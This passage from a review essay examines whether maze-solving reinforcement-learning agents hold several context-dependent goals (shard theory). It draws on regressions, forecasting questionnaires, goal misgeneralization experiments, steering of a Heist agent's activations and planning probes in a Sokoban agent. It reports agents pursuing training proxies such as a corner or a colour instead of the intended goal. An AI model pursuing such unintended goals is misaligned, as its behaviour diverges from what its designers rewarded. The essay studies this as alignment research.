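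The oddest part of this objective is its assumption that the agent doesn't know reaching the cheese ends the episode. If the agent knew, it would expect to lose all its later turns near the corner by taking the cheese, and a single bonus of 0.9 couldn't make up for that. The assumption has some basis, since the network never observed anything after reaching the cheese, but it makes the objective look tailored to the results.

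Grietzer and Turner did not fit this objective to their data. They were "somewhat skeptical" that such models would pass a numerical test, but said the models deserved a fair chance. A reasonable test would be to estimate the bonus, the discount rate and the randomness of the mouse's choices from some of the 5,239 mazes, then predict the mouse's behaviour in the rest. The three-feature regression got 82.4 per cent right with four fitted numbers. If an objective with three fitted numbers did as well, the regressions would no longer be evidence for the view that the mouse has several goals.

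Some objective will always fit the mouse's behaviour, because it can assign value to whatever the mouse does on each square. Grietzer and Turner therefore defended shard theory as the more compact description. They suspected that any accurate utility function would have to combine the distances in a way that looks "gerrymandered", while a shard description would explain the same combination by its resemblance to past rewards. Compactness is a reasonable standard, but their own four-part rival is compact enough to compete with the shard description.

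### Dynamic inconsistency

Grietzer and Turner also weakly suspected that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within one maze change as it moves. This would be harder to explain with a fixed objective than any of the distance effects.

If the agent with two fixed values prefers the cheese when it reaches the decision square, moving toward the cheese strengthens that preference. After s steps, the cheese is s steps closer and the corner is s steps farther away, so d_c − d_k has fallen by 2s. The agent therefore has no reason to turn back. The same argument works for any form of discounting in which value falls with path distance.

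An agent with a fixed objective may prefer the corner at the decision square, yet prefer the cheese if an experimenter places the agent farther along the cheese's branch. The published mazes in which the arrows turn to the cheese only at close range are therefore compatible with a fixed objective. A maze would be evidence against a fixed objective if the arrow at the decision square pointed into the cheese's branch and another arrow, farther along that branch, pointed back out.

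Data from decision squares can't reveal such a reversal, because they record the mouse's choice at only one position per maze. They can't distinguish a mouse whose priorities shift as it walks from one with a complicated but stable objective. Vector fields could, since they show the policy's tendencies on every open square. Only the two branches beyond the decision square are informative here, because the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction from the squares before it.

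The maze network suits this test because it receives the whole maze at every step and has no memory, so a reversal could not come from discovering or forgetting something on the way. A reversal could still come from a navigation error, so convincing evidence would require reversals that follow a pattern across many mazes. Grietzer and Turner called the vector fields valuable evidence on this point, but did not report how often reversals occur.

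### One score for each object

The best recent evidence for a compact objective comes from mazes in which the agent chooses between two objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object, and others trained on one and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

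Nothing in training required these choices to form a pattern. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The scores determine the probability of preferring object A to object B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

No set of scores would fit an agent that favoured A over B, B over C, and C over A. Across 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce agents whose choices in unfamiliar situations look much like they follow one stable ranking.

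This doesn't contradict the results from the cheese mazes, because Brown and Young averaged over the situations that matter for shard theory. Each probability comes from 100 different mazes, with the objects at varying distances. Distance could strongly influence the agent in each maze and still leave its average preference steady. Measuring the distances in every episode would show whether one score per object is enough or the scores need to change with context.

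Brown and Young also modelled where the scores come from. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features, and training on an object raises those weights until the total reaches a target. In a simplified case, the target is 4 and all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If training then switches to a black cross, the black cross already has a value of 2, so black rises only to 1 and cross rises to 3. An agent trained only on the black cross would have a weight of 2 for each feature.

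The example reproduces two patterns that Brown and Young found in the real agents. The preference for red persists after red stops earning reward, and the repeated feature becomes stronger while the new feature gains less than it would have alone. In the real agents, shape tended to influence preferences more than colour did, so the full model lets some features gain weight faster than others. It also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The model uses the same 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for little of the variation.

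A score of this kind is a utility function built from separate tendencies that past rewards strengthened. For these agents, a single objective and a collection of learned attractions may be two descriptions of the same thing. The descriptions differ only if the relative strengths of the attractions change from one situation to another.

### Was the agent too weak?

The critic who predicted that small improvements in training would produce a pure cheese-finder also doubted that this network could teach us much about more capable systems, which might learn an explicit route-finding procedure such as Dijkstra's algorithm. The critic expected that, as performance improved, describing the agent as a cheese-finder would become both simpler and more accurate than shard theory, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability.

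Turner thought this was wrong and offered to bet on it. He replied that the network had trained until it got the cheese in nearly every episode, so it was strong enough for the task. Langosco and colleagues had also trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, which also learned to get the cheese every time. Ulisse Mini had retrained networks with the original architecture and found that they behaved similarly.

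These replies answer the objection that the network was too small well, and Mini's retraining makes it unlikely that the behaviour was an accident of one training run. But the replies don't address the objection that the training was too narrow. All the training mazes had cheese near the top right, so an agent could score perfectly on them while having any of many different goals in other mazes. The architecture may matter too. Turner thought a convolutional network was very unlikely to learn an explicit search, but some recurrent networks trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban do learn to plan.

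The critic proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes, with cheese only in the top-right 5 × 5 region, and then testing it with the cheese anywhere. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one network to predict how the environment will change, another to estimate value, and a third to choose actions. The original network had succeeded in about 69 per cent of the test mazes, according to the count available at the time.

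The critic gave a 50 per cent chance that DreamerV3 would get the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Turner gave no probabilities, but said he would be "somewhat surprised" by a result above 90 per cent and "very surprised" by one above 99. He expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still miss the cheese in some test mazes, and thought retargeting had a good chance of working on it. He added that the comparison would be substantially different if DreamerV3 used its predictions to plan while running the maze. The critic replied that it does no tree search at that stage.

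The two disagreed less than the argument suggests, since neither expected the agent to find the cheese almost every time. Nobody appears to have published results from the test.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would leave much of the theoretical dispute open, because it could have either one fixed objective or a cheese shard strong enough to outweigh any others in every maze. The critic argued that the distance effects would matter only for agents that often miss the cheese, a narrow and artificial condition. This objection fairly limits what the regressions can establish about other agents, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of an agent that does miss the cheese.

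### Varying the cheese's position

The critic also suggested keeping the network but changing the training mazes. In one version, the cheese would be in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner region, which the critic expected to raise the success rate well above 69 per cent. In another, it would be in one of 25 fixed squares scattered across the whole maze, the same number as in the 5 × 5 region. Turner doubted that slight changes would remove the competing behaviour, but he agreed that training with the scattered squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a "global cheese-shard". He guessed that a mouse trained on the two corners would usually end up far to the right, either high or low, when it missed the cheese.

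The closest published experiment is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. It uses new 13 × 13 mazes, called Cheese in the Corner, in which the cheese is in the exact top-left corner except in a fraction α of the training mazes, where it can be anywhere. The researchers varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent and trained eight agents per setting for 200 million steps, using PPO and a network similar to the one in the earlier work. They then tested the agents on mazes with the cheese placed at random.

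With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner until α reached about 10 per cent. This is much more variety than the 2 per cent of levels that made such a difference in CoinRun.

A little variety in where the cheese is placed during training may not be enough to keep the agent from learning to ignore it. Suppose the best possible score in any maze is at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 otherwise, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that ignores the cheese. Whether it does depends on which habits the network learns most easily.

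The alternative in the paper's title is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. If the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse, the best possible score is 0.999^19 ≈ 0.98. A mouse that waits in an empty corner scores 0, so its regret is about 0.98. An adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing mazes like this one until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Because the agent observes the whole maze, it could in principle have no regret in any maze. An agent whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore scores within ε of the best possible average on any mix of mazes.

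The adversary keeps a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also adds edited copies of these mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese when α was 1 per cent, and some did so at lower values. When the edits could move the cheese, the advanced version succeeded even though every original training maze had the cheese in the corner.

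The researchers tested one agent from each setting on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Agents with more varied training or more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed at isolated ones. An agent with a fixed cheese-seeking objective and good navigation should not have these gaps, but poor navigation could explain them as easily as a competing goal.

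Longer training was a poor substitute for variety. The researchers tested this in a second set of mazes, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the agent could learn to pursue the dish instead. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1 per cent of training mazes, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. When they were apart even less often, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

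The dish mazes also suggest that an agent's goal depends on how the network receives its input. In the main experiment, the input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input included each position once, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to misgeneralization. Neither object had become more rewarding, so the difference must have come from how easily the network could learn to use each position.

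This evidence supports the critic's view that more varied training can produce something close to a cheese-finder, and Turner's view that slight changes often won't. It is less informative about the 5 × 5 network, because in Cheese in the Corner an agent could ignore the cheese and still earn nearly full reward when α was small. The 5 × 5 network could not earn nearly full reward that way, and it learned a mixture of behaviours instead.

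*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* reports an experiment closer to that network's training. The researchers trained new agents on the original maze game, with cheese regions of different sizes, for 75 million steps. For a second set of agents, they paused training two thirds of the way through and ran the agents in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. The language model GPT-4 Turbo picked the better run from each pair it was shown. The researchers used about 1,800 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts such choices. This model then rewarded the agents for the rest of their training in the original mazes.

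The second set did better when the cheese was in new places for seven of the ten region sizes, including 5 × 5, and about equally well for the other three. The improvement was largest for the 4 × 4 region and absent for the 1 × 1 region, where the cheese is always in the corner. All the agents still earned the maximum reward in training. The agents' later training mazes were no more varied than before, but the reward model had been trained on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, so it indirectly exposed the agents to some of that variety.

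## Did shard theory predict the results better than other views?

A result supports a theory more strongly if people with other views didn't expect it. In early 2023, after finishing their first experiments on the maze network but before releasing any results, Turner, Mini and Grietzer published a questionnaire so that readers could record their forecasts. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, because readers tend to assume that researchers publish only what worked.

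### The questions

Readers first had to predict what the 5 × 5 network's mouse would do when the cheese was outside the historical goal region, and which features of a maze would affect its behaviour. An appendix listed eleven statements that were more exact. According to ten of them, the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when a particular distance was shorter and the other distances were held constant. According to the last, a long path to the cheese matters only because it gives the mouse more opportunities to stray.

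Other questions were about whether the team could edit the network to change the mouse's behaviour. One was whether they could make the mouse reach the cheese 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent less often without greatly reducing its visits to the corner. Another was whether they could send it to a range of places, in at least 75 per cent of random mazes, by changing only a tiny share of the activations. A third was whether they could change where it was trying to go without harming its ability to solve mazes. Readers also divided their confidence over whether the network had a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or something weirder.

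The last group compared the policy with the value estimate. The two agree if, for example, the network values the square on the left at 5 and the square on the right at 10, and the policy favours going right. Readers estimated how often the two would agree at decision squares, on all squares of the test mazes, and in the historical goal region during training.

The team members recorded their own predictions throughout the project and said they would publish them in a retrospective, but they don't appear to have done so. Outsiders therefore can't compare the forecasts of people who believed in shard theory with everyone else's.

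### What readers expected

Five sets of public answers included a credence for a single objective. The last column of the table gives the credence that changing at most 0.01 per cent of activations would be enough to steer the mouse.

| Expected behaviour | Single objective | Several goals | Something weirder | Team will find two sub-policies | Steering with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in general, to the cheese when near | 10% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 15% |
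| Top right first, with cheese more likely in small mazes or near the top right | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Spreading procedure near the cheese, rules of thumb farther away | 0.5% | – | 99% | – | 35% |
| Straight to the top-right square, taking cheese only if it is close to there | 10% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Stuck between the cheese and the top right | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85% | 1% |

The respondent in the first row thought that "go to the right in general" and "when near the cheese navigate to it" would be the simplest algorithm to learn. This person had talked to the team about the results and warned that their answers might be slightly spoiled.

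Another reader gave no three-way split but wrote down forecasts without looking at anyone else's. This reader expected the mouse to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes. In very large ones, the reader expected it to go to the top-right region first and then look for the cheese. In Turner's later summary of his own forecast, the mouse would tend to go to the top-right 5 × 5 squares and search for cheese there, because training had reinforced cheese-seeking most strongly in that region. Turner's reason came from shard theory, but the reader made much the same forecast without mentioning the theory.

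### Scoring the behaviour

Most respondents correctly expected a mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, though some underestimated how much the mouse would seek cheese. The respondent in the first row suggested that the mouse might ignore any cheese more than five squares away, but in ordinary mazes it often turns toward the cheese from much farther away.

The respondent in the second row did better, predicting that the mouse would be less likely to get the cheese the farther the cheese was from the top-right region. Distance from the corner was the strongest influence in the regressions.

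The respondent who assigned 80 per cent probability to a single objective came closest to predicting that the mouse would reach neither the cheese nor the top right in some mazes. This respondent thought the mouse would be drawn towards both and settle somewhere between them.

One reader gave credences for all eleven statements in the appendix. Six of them can be compared with published evidence:

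| Statement | Credence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter path from cheese to top-right square favours cheese | 92% | Opposite sign |
| Shorter straight line from cheese to top-right square favours cheese | 90% | Strong support |
| Shorter path from decision square to cheese favours cheese | 73% | Good support |
| Shorter straight line from decision square to cheese favours cheese | 70% | Weak support |
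| Shorter straight line from decision square to 5 × 5 region favours cheese | 40% | Opposite sign |
| Path distance to cheese matters only because the mouse may stray | 40% | Edited mazes suggest otherwise |

This reader's most confident forecast was wrong.

The fifth row is awkward for shard theory. Mini and colleagues expected this effect because a decision square near the corner resembles the situations in which the mouse earned its rewards, which is the kind of reasoning shard theory recommends. The coefficient had the expected sign only when they used the feature alone. Even if the sign reversal is a statistical artefact, they didn't find the effect they expected, and a reader who gave it a 40 per cent chance made a better forecast.

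### Scoring the edits

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of a step toward the cheese by about 96 per cent. If that is a fair proxy for how often the mouse reaches the cheese, the team passed the 90 per cent threshold but missed the 99 per cent one. Three sets of predictions had given the team a 50, 66 and 70 per cent chance of passing the 90 per cent threshold, and a 25, 60 and 55 per cent chance of passing the 99 per cent threshold.

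This edit may not count, because the questionnaire excluded trivial edits, such as copying in the activations from the same maze with the cheese in the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector is nearly as trivial when the mouse is on its starting square, though less so when it is elsewhere in the maze.

Retargeting was a bigger surprise. One activation is about 0.003 per cent of the layer the team edited, and eleven are about 0.03 per cent. The respondent in the first row had given a 75 per cent chance that such steering would be impossible at any of the listed levels. Although the team never tested the exact criterion, which required success in 75 per cent of random mazes and left "a range of maze destinations" undefined, the mouse was clearly easier to redirect than most of these respondents expected.

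This would be impressive evidence for shard theory if its proponents had predicted it, but Turner recorded no forecast before trying the edit. Respondents who believed in several goals weren't more optimistic about steering either. The two who gave the most weight to several goals assigned probabilities of 10 and 15 per cent to the 0.01 per cent threshold, while the two who most favoured "something weirder" assigned it 35 and 40 per cent.

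Readers also disagreed about whether the team could change the mouse's goal without damaging its navigation, giving probabilities from about 12 to 80 per cent. The mouse did navigate competently after retargeting, which seems to favour the respondent who gave 80 per cent, who was also the one confident that the mouse had a single objective. But the respondent who gave 12 per cent had made an exception for edits that only change where the network perceives the cheese. The team's edits may do only that, so the low forecast could still be right.

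The reader who distinguished small mazes from large ones also made two forecasts about the largest mazes, each with 75 per cent confidence. One was that the mouse would reach cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners less than a third of the time. Later results for the bottom-right corner fit this forecast.

The other forecast was that the team would find no edit that sent the mouse to those corners at least a third of the time. Going by Turner's rough estimates, this was probably wrong for the top left corner and correct for the bottom right.

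### Questions without a public answer

When this reader asked for the figures, Turner said that the team didn't have answers to all the questions. He had included some so that readers couldn't guess what the team had found. Several of the unanswered questions would have been informative:

- **Value estimate and policy:** At decision squares, one respondent gave 85 per cent to the two agreeing at least three quarters of the time, and another gave 20 per cent. Mini and colleagues said they hoped to release Ulisse Mini's work on this.
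- **Probes for the cheese's coordinates:** Credences that a simple probe halfway through the network would be more than 70 per cent accurate ranged from 60 to 80 per cent. The team also left its probe results for later. The 2024 course project tested probes for the cheese's presence and its distance from the mouse, which is a different question.
- **Further training:** Readers forecast whether the team could easily produce a pure cheese-finder with less than a tenth of the original training, or 20 million steps. Their credences ran from 0.001 to 85 per cent.

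Turner published a few of his early probability estimates, but they were about the editing method. Besides a forecast about language models, he gave the method a 50 per cent chance of working on agents trained to play Atari games and a 70 per cent chance of matching the optimised edits that Hilton and colleagues had used in CoinRun. By March 2023 he had lowered the Atari figure to 30 per cent and then raised it to 80. Success on Atari would show that the method is useful, but not that the agents' goals depend on context.

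### How much the forecasts can show

Suppose a result has probability p according to shard theory and q according to another view. Observing it multiplies the odds in favour of shard theory by p / q. Since p is at most 1, the multiplier is at most 1 / q.

Respondents gave a 60 to 85 per cent chance that the team would find at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Even if shard theory had predicted this with certainty, the finding would multiply the odds favouring it over the view of the most doubtful respondents by at most 1.7. Someone who began with 50 per cent confidence in shard theory would end with about 63 per cent. Mini and colleagues noted that recent forecasters had expected the network not to have a single goal.

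The team also weakened this question by asking for the probability that "we will conclude" that there were two sub-policies, which made the team the judge of its own hypothesis. One respondent declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". Another reader suggested that the team record what it would expect if each of its assumptions were true or false, because a wrong forecast is easy to explain away afterwards.

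These calculations are only rough, because the respondents were a handful of volunteers rather than spokespeople for rival theories. They came from a forum where Turner often wrote about shard theory, and some may have used it in their forecasts. Turner had also watched videos of the trained agents before considering any experiments, so his own expectations about their behaviour weren't blind.

A sharper test was whether the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese affected the agent's behaviour after controlling for path distance. This was the only behavioural experiment that Turner proposed before the project began. A clear effect would have been strong evidence against the view that the agent cares only about discounted reward, but the evidence for an effect was weak.

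Even a clear effect would have done less to distinguish shard theory from the view that the network learned simple visual rules. The respondent in the first row of the table of goals expected straight-line distance, but not path distance, to matter. The reader who answered the appendix gave the effect a 70 per cent chance, so finding it could multiply the odds of shard theory over that reader's view by at most 1.4.

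### Does training select goals that maximise reward?

Turner also used the 5 × 5 network to argue against a common view of reinforcement learning, in which training selects the policies that earn the most reward. On this view, inductive biases, which make a network learn some solutions more readily than others, only decide between policies that earn the same reward.

The 1 × 1 network fits this view, because going to the corner was enough to earn full reward in its training. Turner argued that the 5 × 5 network doesn't fit, because its mouse also had to find the cheese. He reasoned that if reward took strict priority, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, but the trained mouse sometimes goes to the corner. He concluded that the result refutes "extremely confident" versions of the claim that training selects for reward-maximising goals.

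One reader doubted that anyone holds such a view. If reward came strictly first, the reader replied, training would nearly always produce a network that memorised its training data, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. The reader thought inductive biases clearly do more than break ties. This reply accepts Turner's conclusion but implies that few people dispute it, so the result does little to favour shard theory over more moderate views.

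The argument also has a gap, because strict selection for reward could have produced the 5 × 5 network. A mouse that goes to the cheese when the cheese is near the top right corner, and to the corner otherwise, earns full reward in every training maze. Inductive biases could then determine what the network does when the cheese is elsewhere. Turner's example does refute the narrower idea that each goal inside a trained agent must be able to earn full reward by itself.

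*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay linked in the questionnaire, addresses a different belief, that very capable policies will pursue reward itself. It defines a reward optimiser as one that prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The mouse never faced that choice in the maze experiments. When it went to an empty corner, it got neither the cheese nor the reward, so those trips can't show which it would prefer.

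### Turner's claims, one by one

The first claim, that an agent has several goals and the situation determines which are active, has been tested the most. The mouse's destination depends on the situation, which rules out a fixed preference for the corner. But this doesn't rule out a more complicated single objective, because nobody has fitted one to the data and compared it with the shard account.

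The evidence is mixed on whether past rewards predict which goals are active. The mouse pursues cheese more when the cheese is near the corner, where it earned its rewards. But the same reasoning predicted the wrong sign for the effect of the decision square's distance from the historical goal region. It also suggests that the effect of the cheese's distance to the corner should weaken in networks trained with larger cheese regions, which does not seem to happen.

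Experimenters can separately alter parts of the network that make the agent seek cheese, as the claim about subshards requires. But they have not shown that these parts are small goals of their own, because there is little evidence that channels 42 and 55 play different roles.

Turner's claim that thinking in terms of several contextual goals is useful is harder to test. He wrote that he wouldn't have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, and that it helped him reach the truth faster. He also said he hadn't yet worked out carefully how much credit the theory deserved, and expected the answer to depend on his recorded predictions. At least one of the interventions, the cheese vector, had another source of inspiration. A fair test would need a second team to study the same network with a different theory in mind.

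The experiments did not test the most ambitious of the five claims, that observers can use an agent's reinforcement schedule to predict which goals it will form. Langosco and colleagues had already trained the maze network and described its tendency to head for the corner before Turner's team began. The team could explain that tendency by where the cheese had been during training, but explaining a known result is much easier than predicting it. Turner did correctly predict whether the cheese vector would work on the other networks, but that prediction did not concern which goals they had learned.

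The closest thing to a real test was Turner's guess, in his exchange with the critic, about where a mouse trained with cheese in two corner regions would go when it missed the cheese. The critic had no strong view. No one had trained such an agent when Turner made his guess, and neither of them appears to have trained one afterwards.

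## Do other game-playing agents hold separate goals inside?

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese, and could redirect the mouse by changing them. If shard theory is right that goals generally consist of small circuits, other agents should contain similar circuits. The most informative comparison is with an agent that must collect several different objects in one game. Other researchers have found networks that plan their moves, which might seem to be evidence for a single fixed objective rather than a collection of context-dependent goals.

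### Detecting an object and wanting it

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues used small edits to blind a CoinRun agent to certain objects, which suggests that its network handled different objects at least partly separately. But as with the cheese vector, hiding an object from an agent doesn't show whether the agent has a separate goal for it.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* shows how an arbitrary detail of the way an agent detects its goal can look like a preference. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, as though they cared more about colour than shape. The paper repeated this test in small mazes with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set each network's initial weights and training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred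 the gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

The explanation is probably how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the red grid can barely detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and may recognise the line by its shape. Both methods earned full reward in training.

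This fits poorly with Turner's claim that an observer can predict an agent's goals from its reinforcement schedule. All 100 agents earned the same reward for reaching the same object, yet they pursued different things afterwards. The schedule narrows the possible goals but doesn't determine which one a particular agent will learn. In a further batch of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

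### Is the corner a stop on the way to the cheese?

Trim and Grayston re-examined a maze-trained network's tendency to head for the top right corner. In a maze without cheese, the network assigned a probability of more than 80 per cent to moving up. That could have been a simple habit of moving up, so they drew a maze in which the path to the corner began with a step to the left. The network assigned that step a probability of 96 per cent.

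Trim and Grayston also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. With cheese in the bottom left, the network gave moving right a probability of 69 per cent, and the map showed that the cheese had only a slight influence on the output. They wondered whether the corner was a subgoal, a place the mouse visits first on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse that starts in the corner should head for the cheese. In the maze where they tried this, the network gave moving down a probability of about 51 per cent and moving left, toward the cheese, less than 10 per cent.

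This counts against the subgoal idea and suggests that the corner itself attracts the mouse. But each test used a single maze. Trim and Grayston's work adds to the evidence about the mouse's behaviour, but they didn't repeat the edits to the cheese-tracking channels.

### An agent with four things to collect

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town extended the maze work to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent must reach a gem in a maze. Up to three locked doors block the way, and the agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open them. The author trained a network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, following a design from Hilton and colleagues. After about 800 million steps of PPO, the agent had mastered the game, averaging a reward of 9.99.

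The author then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent no longer needed the keys and could walk straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

An agent that worked out the quickest way to its reward would have gone to the gem, but this one kept to an order that had always been right in training, when every key had a lock to open. Shard theory explains this easily, because in mazes with a blue key, going to it first had always led to reward. A fixed ranking of the four objects, like the scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, explains it just as well. Behaviour in one maze isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it matters what inside the network selects the target.

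### The same channels for every target

The cheese-tracking channels suggest that the Heist network might have separate channels for each object, such as the blue key or the green key. To test this, the author placed an object at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze. At every step of the agent's walk, the author recorded the activations once with each of the four objects in that spot, keeping the rest of the image the same.

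The same channels responded to all four objects. Over the walk, a channel's average activation rose and fell in much the same way whichever object was present, but at a different level for each. The correlations between the four activation curves averaged 0.956 in the second-to-last convolutional layer and 0.931 in the last. These high correlations are unsurprising, because the agent took the same walk each time. The differences in level matter more, because they mean that a channel's activation carries information about which object is present.

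The network does have specialised detectors in its first convolutional layer. Five single channels each identified the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five did so for the red key, and three for the gem. Later layers combine these signals, so separate detectors early in a network don't guarantee separate goals later on.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

If the level of activation helps determine the target, then shifting the whole layer up or down might change where the agent goes. The author tested this by adding the same number k to every activation in a layer:

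a′ = a + k

This is activation steering with the simplest possible vector. In the cross maze, it redirected the agent to other objects:

| Convolutional layer | Offset k | Object collected first |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Last | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Second | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

Offsets in the first layer worked best for the gem, sending the agent to it up to 50 per cent of the time. The agent generally still navigated well, although it more often collected nothing at extreme offsets. Vectors modelled on the cheese vector, which pushed the agent toward or away from one object, gave much poorer control.

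However, the author found it hard to predict which offset value would lead to which object. Targeting the red key, for example, requires a negative offset in the last layer but a positive one in the second.

### Marking places to go

The author traced these levels to a mechanism called spatial gating. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to near zero. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end.

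This accounts for part of the offset result. If the rise in that channel is spread evenly over the three keys, it comes to about 3.9 per key. Adding 4.8 would then make the layer look roughly as it does when the agent already has the blue key, so the agent goes for the green one. The explanation works less well for the red key, because an offset of about 8 should correspond to already having two keys, yet the best result for red in this layer came from a negative offset, which should correspond to an even earlier stage of the game. The author suggests some kind of wraparound effect may be responsible but is unsure.

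In a more direct test, the author erased the markers by setting the activations in three arms of the cross maze to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the other three. It avoided the erased arms even when the author shuffled the objects among them. Erasing 13 of 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

The shuffling result matters most for shard theory. The markers influence where the agent goes regardless of which object is at that location, so erasing them doesn't remove a blue-key goal and leave a green-key goal intact. This is hard to reconcile with Turner's claim about separate subshards, because the four targets seem to share most of their machinery. But the target changes as the agent collects keys, which fits Turner's claim that context determines which goals are active. An agent could therefore satisfy one of his claims without satisfying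 the other.

The Heist results also suggest that the cheese-tracking channels might mark anything worth reaching, rather than cheese specifically. In a maze with only one object, the two kinds of channel would look the same. A general marker would explain why a single large value in channel 55 attracts the mouse to an empty square. But a fully general marker should also mark the top-right corner, and Mini and colleagues don't report that the cheese-tracking channels do.

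### Are the shared channels really shared?

A channel that responds to four objects might carry a mixture of four separate signals. Researchers often look for such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the Heist channels were mixtures, the autoencoder should have found separate features for the blue key, the green key and the other objects.

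The author trained five autoencoders on each of the last two convolutional layers, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent performed about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals. But the features behaved much like the channels. The author could redirect the agent toward different objects by setting a single feature to different values at one place in the maze.

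This supports the idea that the sharing is real but doesn't prove it. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers almost perfectly, so they may have largely copied the layers' structure. Stronger sparsity pressure might have separated the signals.

Most of the successful edits to single channels and features also needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of those in normal play. The author warns that such edits show what the network's weights make possible, but may not show how the agent normally chooses. The uniform offsets and the value of +5.5 in channel 55 have the same weakness. Erasing a region is better evidence because zero is within the normal range. All these results come from one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

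### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The maze experiments and the Heist study left open whether an agent works out a route before it moves. The best evidence that a network can learn to do this from reward alone comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent with no built-in model of the game. Its convolutional network has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

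The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions form routes between boxes and targets, and these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as if the agent had used the time to improve its plan.

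To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that had a short and a long solution. They added vectors from the probes to the agent's activations, marking the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as its next direction. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
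|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the routes. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent appears to replace an unworkable route with a better one.

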